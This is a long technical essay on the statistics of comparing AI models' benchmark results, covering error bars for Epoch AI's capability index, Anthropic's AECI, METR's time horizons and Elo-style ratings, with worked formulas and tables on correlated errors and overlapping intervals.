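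Selective reporting by developers is probably a smaller problem for recent pairs. Epoch AI relies on scores reported by developers for 14 of the 59 benchmarks, and these are mainly older tests, such as HellaSwag and TriviaQA, that provide little information about frontier models.

The fit can also count the same evidence twice. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the answers to the questions would be the same. The current list contains several closely related benchmarks, including two editions of the ARC-AGI puzzles and two of OSWorld, a test of computer use. When a model does unexpectedly well on both members of a pair, the fit treats this as two independent pieces of evidence. In the extreme case where every benchmark had a twin with identical deviations, the intervals would be about 29% too short. This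 is the same error as ignoring clusters of related questions, but with benchmarks instead of questions. To fix it, Ho and colleagues favour fitting the index to answers on individual questions, but most benchmarks don't publish these.

### Benchmarks too easy for the newer model

A score near 100% says little about how far a model is above a benchmark. The noise shrinks as scores approach the ceiling, but the curve flattens faster. If the benchmark's difficulty and slope were known exactly, and leaving aside scores so close to the ceiling that clipping matters, one score would locate a model with a standard error of roughly

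2σ/(α√(p(1 − p)))

where σ is the benchmark's noise level at an expected score of 50%. With a noise level of 0.1 and ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, this gives:

| Expected score | Standard error from one benchmark | Benchmarks needed to match one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 points | 1 |
| 80% | 2.4 points | 1.6 |
| 90% | 3.2 points | 2.8 |
| 95% | 4.4 points | 5.3 |
| 99% | 9.6 points | 25 |

Suppose a predecessor scores 80% on each of four such benchmarks and its successor scores 95% on each. Although both models are scored on the same benchmarks, the standard error is 1.2 points for the predecessor, 2.2 for the successor and 2.5 for the gap between them. Adding a benchmark on which the successor scores 50% would cut the successor's standard error to 1.4 points. Adding another easy benchmark would barely reduce it.

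Epoch AI guards against the worst cases by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing and known errors. This condition can be hard for the newest models to meet, because it requires four benchmarks difficult enough to keep their scores below 90%.

Almost every model does badly on a hard new benchmark at first, so nearly all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The fit may then overestimate the capability of the first model to do well on such a benchmark, while barely raising the estimate for a predecessor that scored 2%. As stronger models are tested on the benchmark, its estimated difficulty should fall, and so should the first model's lead. A gap measured in the week of a release is therefore less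 reliable than one from a refit a few months later.

### Abilities that do not lie on one line

The index summarizes each model's capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. They found that it explained an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The prediction errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. They cite an analysis by Epoch AI's Greg Burnham that found two main components in the same data. One was general capability, and the other, which he named "Claudiness", was strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

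When two models have different strengths, which one is ahead can depend on the subject. In September 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the general index, 166 to 164. On the software engineering version of the index, which uses only benchmarks from that field, Fable 5.1 was ahead by 3 points, 167 to 164. More data on the existing benchmarks could make both gaps very precise, but they could still have opposite signs. An interval for the general gap covers uncertainty about a weighted average of abilities, which is of little use to someone choosing a coding model.

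Differences in profile matter less between successive models from one developer, if both were tested on a similar mix of benchmarks. Epoch AI has found that Claude models do unexpectedly well in software engineering across most generations, so this advantage raises the scores of both the older and the newer model. But suppose Claude models perform 3 points above their general level on coding benchmarks and 3 points below it on others. If half of the older model's benchmarks are about coding and three-quarters of the newer one's are, the change of mix alone raises the newer model's score by about 1.5 points.

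The shared profile also affects the length of the interval. Epoch AI's fit treats every deviation from an expected score as independent noise, even when a model and its successor deviate in the same direction on the same benchmarks. If their deviations have a correlation of 0.5 and cause all the error in the gap, the true standard error is 71% of the one the draws imply. For rivals with opposite strengths, a correlation of −0.3 would make the true standard error 14% larger than the draws imply. The draws may therefore overstate the uncertainty in a new Claude's lead over the previous one and understate the uncertainty in its lead over a Gemini model.

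A multidimensional index would describe the profiles directly. With two abilities, the term α(C − D) becomes a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ − d, where x₁ and x₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the weights the benchmark puts on them, and d is the benchmark's threshold. The gap between two models is a pair of numbers, one for each ability. If the newer model trails by 3 points in coding and leads by 5 in mathematics, it should do better on any benchmark where coding has less than five-eighths of the weight.

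An index with more dimensions requires more arbitrary choices. A one-dimensional index needs two conventions, one for its zero and one for its unit. A four-dimensional index with no further restrictions needs 20, because its axes can also be tilted and mixed without changing any predicted score. A mostly empty table of results allows many different solutions, so the modeller has to add assumptions, for example that new releases usually improve on old ones. That assumption is awkward when the goal is to find out whether a new release improved. The predicted difference between two models on a given benchmark doesn't depend on how the axes are drawn, so it is the safer quantity to report.

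A simpler answer is to use a separate index for each subject. Epoch AI already publishes these for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It scales them to match the general index, so a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. However, Epoch AI requires only two scores between 5% and 95% in the subject, so a gap in one subject may rest on very few results.

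### Anthropic's index and its error bars

Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, in its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview. It combines Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The fit covers about 300 models, counting each configuration, such as with or without step-by-step reasoning, as a separate model. Anthropic warns that only a few models and evaluations link its internal results to the public ones. Two Claude models can share many internal benchmarks, so their gap is based on direct comparison, while the gap between a Claude model and a rival's model depends on those few links.

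Anthropic's error bars cover the middle 95% of results from 100 refits, each on a random 80% subset of the benchmarks. The bars are too short to be read as 95% confidence intervals for benchmark sampling. Any two subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the refits differ much less than indices built from fresh sets of benchmarks would.

The size of the shortfall is easy to derive if the estimate behaves like an average. Let there be N benchmarks, and let s be the standard deviation of the values they suggest for a model's capability. The average over all N has a standard error of s/√N. A random subset containing a fraction f of them has fN benchmarks, drawn without replacement, and sampling theory gives the variance of its average around the full average as

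(s²/(fN)) × (1 − f) = (s²/N) × (1 − f)/f

The spread of the subset averages is therefore √((1 − f)/f) times the standard error. With f = 0.8, this factor is √(0.2/0.8) = 1/2. If 100 benchmarks give values with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 2.0 points, but averages over random sets of 80 will vary by only 1.0. Keeping 90% of the benchmarks would shrink the spread to a third of the standard error. Keeping half would make the spread equal to the standard error, and a bootstrap that draws N benchmarks with replacement would make it nearly equal.

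A reader can roughly correct the bar by doubling the distance from the estimate to each end. This is approximate because an IRT score is not a plain average. If a few hard benchmarks largely determine a model's position, leaving one out can shift it abruptly, and the ends of the range then depend on which benchmarks were dropped. The ends are also imprecise because, with 100 refits, only two or three results lie beyond each one.

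Doubling also leaves out what Anthropic calls its greatest uncertainty, the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. Redrawing from the same collection can't measure the effect of choosing a different one. If a claim is only about these benchmarks, however, the selection is part of the definition, and the spread over subsets isn't sampling error.

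In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 used the same method. Anthropic reruns the whole fit for each new edition, so both scores in a gap should again come from the same edition. Anthropic fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 as the anchor and mentions no second anchor. The last two columns below give each side of the error bar as a share of the model's distance from that anchor.

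| Model | AECI | Published 95% interval | Lower side | Upper side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 | 11% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 12% | 22% |

Doubling both sides of the bar for Mythos 5.1 gives an interval from about 154 to 176, so the published bar is much too short for a single score. For a gap between two models, omitting the factor of two makes the uncertainty look smaller, while ignoring the shared error makes it look larger. If the two models have equal bars and a reader combines the published bars as if the errors were independent, these mistakes cancel if the errors have a correlation of 0.75. The result overstates the uncertainty of the gap at higher correlations and understates it at lower ones. A single published bar, used as the uncertainty of the gap, is too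 long only if the correlation exceeds 0.875.

The three error bars suggest that the correlation is high. They are lopsided in the same direction, and each side is about the same fraction of the model's distance from the anchor in all three cases. Shared uncertainty about how stretched the scale is would produce this pattern. But three models of similar ability could also have similar bars because hard benchmarks are scarce, even if their errors were independent.

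Mythos 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 1.25 points, and the two readings give very different intervals for that lead. If stretch were the only error, the doubled bars would put the lead between about 1.0 and 1.8 points, a small but definite improvement. If the errors were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −13 to 16. The right interval is presumably between these two, and the 100 refits that Anthropic has already run could narrow it down. Anthropic would subtract one model's score from the other's in each refit, then take the standard deviation of the 100 differences and double it.

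Because of the doubling, the share of refits in which one model leads overstates how certain that lead is. Suppose the newer model led by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across the 100 refits. It would lead in about 98 of them. With the standard error doubled to 3 points, the 95% interval would run from −2.9 to 8.9, and the corresponding share would be 84%.

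## Estimating the gap between two time horizons

METR gives every model it measures the same suite of tasks, so a time horizon mostly avoids the missing results that complicate an index. But a horizon converts success rates into human working time, and those human times contain errors.

### From task results to a horizon

The suite behind METR's public list has 228 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Each AI model attempts each task about six to eight times.

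In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry sets out the curve that METR fits to these results. With time measured in doublings, it is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−b(log₂h − log₂t)))

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes humans time t, h is its 50% horizon and b is the slope. If b is 0.5, the model succeeds on half the tasks at its horizon, 38% of those twice as long and 62% of those half as long. METR picks the h and b that make the observed results most probable. It divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so that twenty variants of one task don't count as twenty separate tests.

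METR calculates the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in January 2026 that readers should take those error bars at face value, and that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

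### Why the intervals widen at the frontier

The tasks that do most to locate a horizon are those the model sometimes fails. For the strongest models, these are the longest tasks, and there are few of them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update that produced the present suite, raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, and the interval for Opus 4.5 shrank sharply. The next model then used up the gain:

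| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Time Horizon 1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 3.6 |

Cotra, who works at METR, gives the figures for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The upper end of the range lies far beyond any task in the suite, because no task is longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6's curve has a slope of about 0.4 per doubling, so the model should still succeed on about 37% of 30-hour tasks. The suite therefore has no tasks long enough that the model nearly always fails, and the data barely constrain the right-hand side of the curve. A redraw of the tasks that happens to omit a few of the hardest can push the 50% point out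 to several days.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". In May METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours and the last point on the old chart, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the models without a published horizon. The chart's successor appeared on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, on which models are weaker than at coding.

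As with index scores, both horizons in a comparison must come from the same edition. The January update raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Opus 4.5's by only 11%, from 289 to 320. Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. Dividing Opus 4.5's new figure by GPT-5's old one would give 2.3, which is wrong for both suites. The November change in the kind of task is larger, so mixing old and new figures is likely to cause a larger error now.

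### Ratios and errors in the human times

Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 hours and its successor has a horizon of 4 hours. Kwa estimates that averaging human times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise them by about 25%. If every task's time rose by exactly that much, the horizons would become 2.5 and 5 hours. The difference would grow from 2 hours to 2.5, but the successor's horizon would still be twice as long. On a log scale, the 25% increase adds the same amount to both horizons, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The gap to estimate is therefore the number of doublings between the two horizons, log₂(hB/hA), where hA is the first model's horizon and hB is its successor's.

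The errors that cancel in this way can be large. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it averages. Taking them into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%, depending on the model and the analysis. Even if one model's horizon rose by 28% and the other's by 47%, their ratio would change by only 15%.

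A percentage error that grows with task length does not cancel out of the ratio. If recorded times are proportional to the true time raised to the power 1.1, so that the overstatement grows by 26% with every tenfold increase in length, then a true ratio of 2 appears as 2.14. Small gaps are affected less, and a ratio of 1.2 would appear as 1.22. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR's stronger professionals tended to do the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look too short and the ratios too small. METR's public data can't test this.

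Errors confined to the longest tasks are worse for comparing adjacent models, because they may affect only the newer one. METR measured human times for 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. Barry found that 80% of METR's estimated times fall within a factor of 4 of the true length, and 80% of single human attempts within a factor of 3. The times recorded for the longest tasks are likely to be too high, since a task can rank among the longest partly because of error. When Barry capped all tasks at 8 hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10–15% and older models' by less.

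Barry also tried adding extra noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons respond, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This cut the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, while the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. If Opus 4.5's horizon were 5 hours and fell by 10%, the ratio of Opus 4.6's horizon to Opus 4.5's would fall from 2.4 to 1.7. The extrapolation is fragile, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. But an interval for the ratio that treats human times as exact omits an error that could halve the newer model's lead.

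### Redrawing the tasks for both models at once

A joint bootstrap gives the ratio an interval directly:

1. Draw families at random with replacement, and then tasks within them. Use the resulting list of tasks for both models.
2. For each task on the list, draw attempts separately for each model.
3. Recompute the family weights, refit both curves and record log₂(hB/hA).
4. Repeat several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval in doublings, and raising 2 to those powers turns them back into ratios.

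Percentiles are better than a standard error because a few redraws produce nearly flat curves and implausibly long horizons. The second step usually matters least. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent given the task's length. Extra attempts therefore add little information, and most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite.

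For its published intervals, METR runs the fit and the bootstrap independently for each model, according to Barry, so one model's hundredth redraw contains different tasks from another's. Subtracting these draws pair by pair would give the same interval as assuming independent errors, however similar the two models were. METR publishes intervals for single horizons and for the trend's doubling time, but its tables have none for the ratio of two models' horizons. It also publishes its analysis code and the results of individual runs, so outsiders can redraw the tasks jointly for both models.

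Until someone does, the variance formula shows how much depends on the missing correlation. On the current suite, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes (117 to 480) and Opus 4.5's is 320 (170 to 729). If the errors are roughly normal on the log scale, the standard errors are 0.52 and 0.54 doublings, and the ratio of 1.5 has these intervals:

| Error correlation | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 4.1 |
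| 0.5 | 0.7 to 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 to 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 to 2.1 |

Opus 4.5's lead becomes significant only if the correlation exceeds about 0.84.

Barry's results give reason to doubt that it is so high for the next pair. He dropped the tasks that METR has made public, about 15% of the suite. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning research tasks caused nearly all of that drop. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of them and from 25% to 100% on another. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem. If the predecessor's horizon were about 5 hours, the ratio would be 2.4 with the public tasks and roughly 1.4 without them.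 A joint bootstrap captures this sensitivity, because any one family is missing from about 37% of the redraws.

### METR's statements about comparisons

Kwa writes that error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" because the models' performance is correlated. He also says it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier, 10% above the previous best or 20% above. METR staff have told critics that differences between models are generally significant, because the wide intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about the task suite, which is the same for every model.

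These statements are consistent once the size of the gap is specified. If "a bit smaller" means that the error of a comparison is 10–20% below that of a single horizon, the correlation is about 0.6 to 0.7. With standard errors like those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the ratio of two horizons then has to reach about 1.8 or 1.9 to be significant. Opus 4.5's horizon is 3.2 times that of Claude Opus 4, well above that threshold, but its lead over GPT-5 is not significant. A lead of 20% would be significant only with a correlation of at least about 0.97.

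So "generally significant" fairly describes the differences between models whose time horizons are at least a doubling apart, but it is unproven for adjacent models. The frontier time horizon doubles about every four months, so many pairs on the chart are far enough apart, but a model and its immediate successor are often closer than that.

METR has published one comparison that shows how much a shared suite can help. When it moved to new evaluation software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both the old system and the new one. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes (49 to 171) under the old system and 78 (39 to 150) under the new. The intervals overlap almost completely, yet a paired test across tasks showed that o3 did significantly better under the old system. METR notes that its intervals overstate the variation between runs because they also include uncertainty from sampling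 the tasks. But comparing a model with itself is the most favourable case, and the test used average success rates, which are easier to estimate precisely than horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed more, from 122 minutes to 164, but METR did not report a significant difference for it.

Small leads should also be ignored because they can come from errors in the fitting method, which a bootstrap doesn't reveal. In March 2026 METR corrected a penalty in its fitting that had mistakenly made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, changed earlier models' horizons less, and tended to raise those of the weakest models. A 20% lead could have come from that mistake alone, and it would have reappeared every time the tasks were resampled.

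### The gap changes with the success rate

A ratio of 50% horizons describes tasks on which the models fail as often as they succeed. Someone who needs more reliable work may prefer the 80% horizon, and the same two curves can give a quite different ratio there. Solving the curve for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

log₂(horizon at p) = log₂h − ln(p/(1 − p))/b

At 80% the last term is 1.386/b. Suppose the stronger model's 50% horizon is twice the weaker one's, and the slopes are 0.6 per doubling for the weaker model and 0.5 for the stronger. The weaker model's 80% horizon is then 2.31 doublings below its 50% horizon, and the stronger model's is 2.77 below. The stronger model loses 0.46 of its one-doubling lead, which leaves a ratio of 2^0.54, or about 1.45. With 50% horizons of 2 and 4 hours:

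| Success rate | Weaker model | Stronger model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.9 hours | 27.3 hours | 2.76 |
| 50% | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2.00 |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 35 minutes | 1.45 |
| 95% | 4.0 minutes | 4.1 minutes | 1.01 |

At slightly higher success rates the weaker model is ahead.

The data rarely support the conclusion that the stronger model is less dependable on easy work. Each curve has only two parameters, and Kwa points out that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizon. Better results on hard tasks can flatten the curve and so lower the 80% horizon, while failures on trivial tasks can flatten it and raise the 50% horizon. Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, a strict improvement. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper without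 the occasional failures on very short tasks.

One remedy is to give all models the same slope. The ratio between two horizons is then the same at every success rate, because raising the success rate lowers both by the same number of doublings. Barry tested about a dozen kinds of curve by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit, and the common slope did best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. In the joint bootstrap, this remedy means estimating one slope for both models, or better, for all models, in each redraw. Sharing a slope also makes the estimate more robust. Correcting for noisy human times lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by only 6% with a common slope, compared with 36% with its own.

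The common slope hides any real difference in reliability. If a decision depends on the 80% horizon, it is worth also fitting separate slopes and recording the ratios at 50% and 80% in each redraw. If the ratio is lower at 80% than at 50% in nearly every redraw, that is evidence of a real difference in reliability, but only if the result holds when the curve is changed. For recent models, Barry found that reasonable alternative curves lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

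### Equal ratios, unequal steps

Comparing time horizons by their ratio assumes that a doubling reflects the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's results for 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the log of human time with a flexible curve that could only rise. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some models of the GPT-4 era, the horizons estimated with the curve fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

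For the strongest models in the data, the straight and flexible curves nearly coincide, so the ratios between their time horizons need little correction. This may not hold for the task suites now coming into use. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the straight line, and a second flat stretch could turn a small improvement into a large ratio. They recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against the time it takes humans, which would show such a stretch.

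Nguyen and Fithian also consider leaving human time out of the final comparison. If all models share a common slope, each model has an ability on the log-odds scale, as in a mixed model. At a slope of 0.5, doubling the horizon raises the log-odds of success by 0.5. On a task that the older model completes half the time, a successor with twice the horizon would succeed 62% of the time.

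## Reading and reporting error bars on a list of models

Most readers have only a list of models with a score and an error bar for each, without question-level results or joint draws. To judge whether the top model is really better than the one below it, they usually take the shortcut of checking whether the two error bars overlap.

### What overlap shows

Suppose both scores have a standard error of σ. Each 95% interval extends 1.96σ either way, so the two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.92σ apart. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero at a smaller gap, which is 2.77σ if the errors are independent, 1.96σ if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.88σ if it is 0.9.

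Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal. Even with independent errors, a reader who calls two models different only when their bars don't overlap is using a significance threshold of about 0.006 instead of the usual 0.05.

If two models' 95% intervals don't overlap, that is good evidence of a difference, because the 95% interval for the gap then excludes zero whatever the correlation between their errors. When each score has a standard error of σ, the intervals separate once the gap exceeds 3.92σ, which is enough even if the errors are perfectly negatively correlated. Bars of one standard error don't give this guarantee because they separate at 2σ. Neither kind of bar accounts for errors left out of its calculation, such as those caused by giving one model a better scaffold.

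Another shortcut is to check whether one model's score lies inside the other's interval. That sets the threshold for a significant difference at 1.96σ, which is right only if the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5.

These shortcuts affect which model counts as the leader. Epoch AI counted 17 models that reached the top of its index between February 2024 and June 2026, staying there for a median of about seven weeks. It treated any increase as a change of leader and noted that some of the differences fall within the confidence intervals. For example, GPT-5 Pro ended GPT-5's lead after 61 days. Because GPT-5 is an anchor fixed at 150, GPT-5 Pro's interval in the September data is also an interval for the gap, and it runs from 1.1 points behind GPT-5 to 2.5 ahead. If only clear changes counted, GPT-5 would have led for 103 days, until Gemini 3 Pro came out.

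### The correlation a lead needs

Two separate intervals contain no information about ρ, but they limit how much it can matter. The gap's standard error is smallest when ρ = 1, where it equals |σA − σB|, and largest when ρ = −1, where it equals σA + σB. The same limits apply to the half-widths of intervals, HA and HB, if both have the same confidence level and are roughly symmetric. A lead larger than HA + HB excludes zero at any correlation, and a lead smaller than |HA − HB| doesn't exclude it at any correlation. Between these limits, the lead excludes zero if

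ρ > (HA² + HB² − gap²)/(2HAHB)

When the half-widths are equal, this simplifies to

ρ > 1 − (gap/H)²/2

If two models have error bars of equal half-width and one leads by that half-width, the error bar on their difference excludes zero only when the correlation between their errors is above 0.5. The correlation must be above 0.875 for a lead of half that size, and above 0.995 for a lead of one-tenth the half-width.

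The next table applies the general formula to the data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026. All seven pairs have overlapping 90% intervals.

| Lead | Gap | Correlation needed to exclude zero at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 over GPT-5.2 | 3.2 points | −0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5 over Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.9 points | −0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 over Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.8 points | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol over GPT-5.5 | 2.4 points | 0.61 |
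| Gemini 3.1 Pro over Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 points | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 over Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0 points | 0.85 |
| Claude Fable 5 over GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 points | 0.97 |

The first two leads are clear even if the errors are independent. The others depend on a correlation that the published intervals don't reveal.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro

The last pair in the table made news in June 2026, when ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. Epoch AI's own table from early July had them in the opposite order, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 points (90% interval 158.4 to 170.3) and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0 (90% interval 158.2 to 169.2).

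The half-widths in July were 5.5 and 5.9 points. With error bars of that length, the one-point lead reported in June would be clear only if the correlation between the two models' errors were above 0.987. The exact width matters little, since half-widths of 6.5 points for both models would raise that threshold only to 0.988. Rounding matters more, because the unrounded lead could have been almost 2 points, which would need a correlation of about 0.94. GPT-5.5 Pro's 0.3-point lead in July was smaller than the difference between the two half-widths, so no correlation could have made it clear.

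Readers can also use Epoch AI's tables to roughly estimate the correlation, ρ. The July table gives GPT-5 an interval from 147.3 to 156.3, even though its score is 150 by definition. The September table leaves that interval blank and measures the other models relative to the anchors. For a model with the same score as GPT-5, the September interval is therefore an interval for the gap between the two, while the July table gives each model its own interval. If the uncertainty in the gap changed little between July and September, readers can solve the formula for ρ.

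GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 each had a half-width of 4.5 points, and the gap between them had a half-width of 1.1, which gives a correlation of 0.97 between their errors. The same calculation for seven other models within a point of GPT-5 gives correlations from 0.87 (Claude Opus 4.5) to 0.96 (Z.ai's GLM-5.1). These are much higher than the correlations between two models' marks on one benchmark, probably because the July error bars included a large uncertainty in the position of the whole scale.

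None of the eight correlations reaches 0.987. This pair also has errors of its own. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a refusal or a fallback to another model on 9% of Claude Fable 5's tasks. If the correlation was 0.93, near the middle of the estimates, the 90% interval for the one-point June lead ran from −1.2 to 3.2. The data could not show which model was ahead, but they determined the gap to within about 2 points, even though each score was uncertain by almost 6.

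A correlation estimated from one set of error bars does not apply to another. Fixing GPT-5 at 150 removed much of the shared error from the September bars, so the same uncertainty in this gap corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 for those bars instead of 0.93. If 0.75 held for every pair in the table above, the first five leads would be clear and the last two would not.

### Ratings from head-to-head contests

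Shared error takes a particularly simple form in head-to-head ratings. The Elo formula gives A's chance of beating B as

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

where RA and RB are the ratings. Only their difference appears in the formula, so the publisher has to choose where the scale's zero lies, as with an index, either by fixing one model's rating or by fixing the average of all ratings.

That choice determines the length of the error bars. Suppose a reference model R has played few contests, which leaves an error of 15 points in its position, while A and B have played many and have independent errors of 5 points each. The table shows the standard errors under three conventions:

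| What the publisher fixes | R's bar | A's bar | B's bar | True SE of the gap A − B | SE of that gap if a reader treats the bars as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R's rating | none | 15.8 | 15.8 | 7.1 | 22.4 |
| A's rating | 15.8 | none | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| The average rating | 10.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 8.8 |

The contests are the same in all three rows, and so is the uncertainty about which of A and B is better. Choosing a poorly measured reference makes every other model look poorly measured. A missing bar on the reference model doesn't mean anyone knows its ability exactly.

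Fixing the average can also make error bars too short for comparing models. If a list has only two models and their average is fixed at 1,500, one rating is too low whenever the other is too high. The errors then have a correlation of −1, so the standard error of the gap is the sum of the two models' standard errors, the largest value the formula allows.

Artificial Analysis rated Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,694 and Claude Opus 5 at 1,685 on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, and called them effectively tied. On the conventional scale, a 9-point lead means winning 51.3% of contests. When two models are nearly equal, n direct contests between them give the gap a standard error of about 347/√n points, so a 9-point lead would need around 5,700 direct contests to be significant. Contests against other models also add some information.

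Artificial Analysis described Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 on GDPval-AA v2 as "within the confidence interval". This could mean the interval for the gap or for one model's rating. Only the first would show that the lead is not significant, so a publisher who uses the phrase should specify the interval.

### Why one bar per model is not enough

Wang argues that a list cannot in general have one error bar per model that works for every comparison. He criticises Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, for combining all of a model's contests into one rating, and CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, for comparing every model with one fixed reference. Both methods lose information specific to a particular pair. If model B usually beats model B′ directly but the two do equally well against every other model, their direct contests are only a small part of the evidence behind their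 ratings.

Suppose two models, B and B′, are similar and a third, A, is very different. The gap between B and B′ has a standard error of 1 point, and the gaps from A to each of them have standard errors of 3 points. If A is the reference model, the error bars on B and B′ are each 3 points. A reader who assumes the two errors are independent would calculate a standard error of 4.2 points for the gap between B and B′, about four times the correct value.

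With only these three models, different error bars would solve the problem. If A is assigned a standard error of 2.92 points and B and B′ 0.71 each, the independence formula gives a standard error of 3 points for both gaps involving A and 1 point for the gap between B and B′. These values are chosen only to produce the right standard errors for the gaps, and no longer describe how well anyone knows each model's score.

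Adding a fourth model can make it impossible to choose one error bar per model that gives the right standard error for every gap. Suppose developer A has two similar models, developer B has two others, and the gaps have standard errors of 1 point within a developer and 3 points across developers. To match the within-developer standard errors, the squares of the four bars must add up to 1² + 1² = 2. To match the cross-developer ones, the same squares must add up to 3² + 3² = 18, so no set of bars can do both.

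This matters more when the pairs differ more. On a typical benchmark, Wang's rule for the standard error of a gap fits most pairs, so one standard error could serve the whole list. He recommends measuring all pairs to check this and find the exceptions. An index is a harder case, because some pairs share most of their benchmarks and others share few.

### Bars drawn for comparison

Two methods from statistics keep one bar per model but change its length. Comparison intervals, which the statisticians Goldstein and Healy proposed, make the overlap test work. For two scores with equal standard errors, the bars should touch when the gap is just significant, so each should be half as long as that gap:

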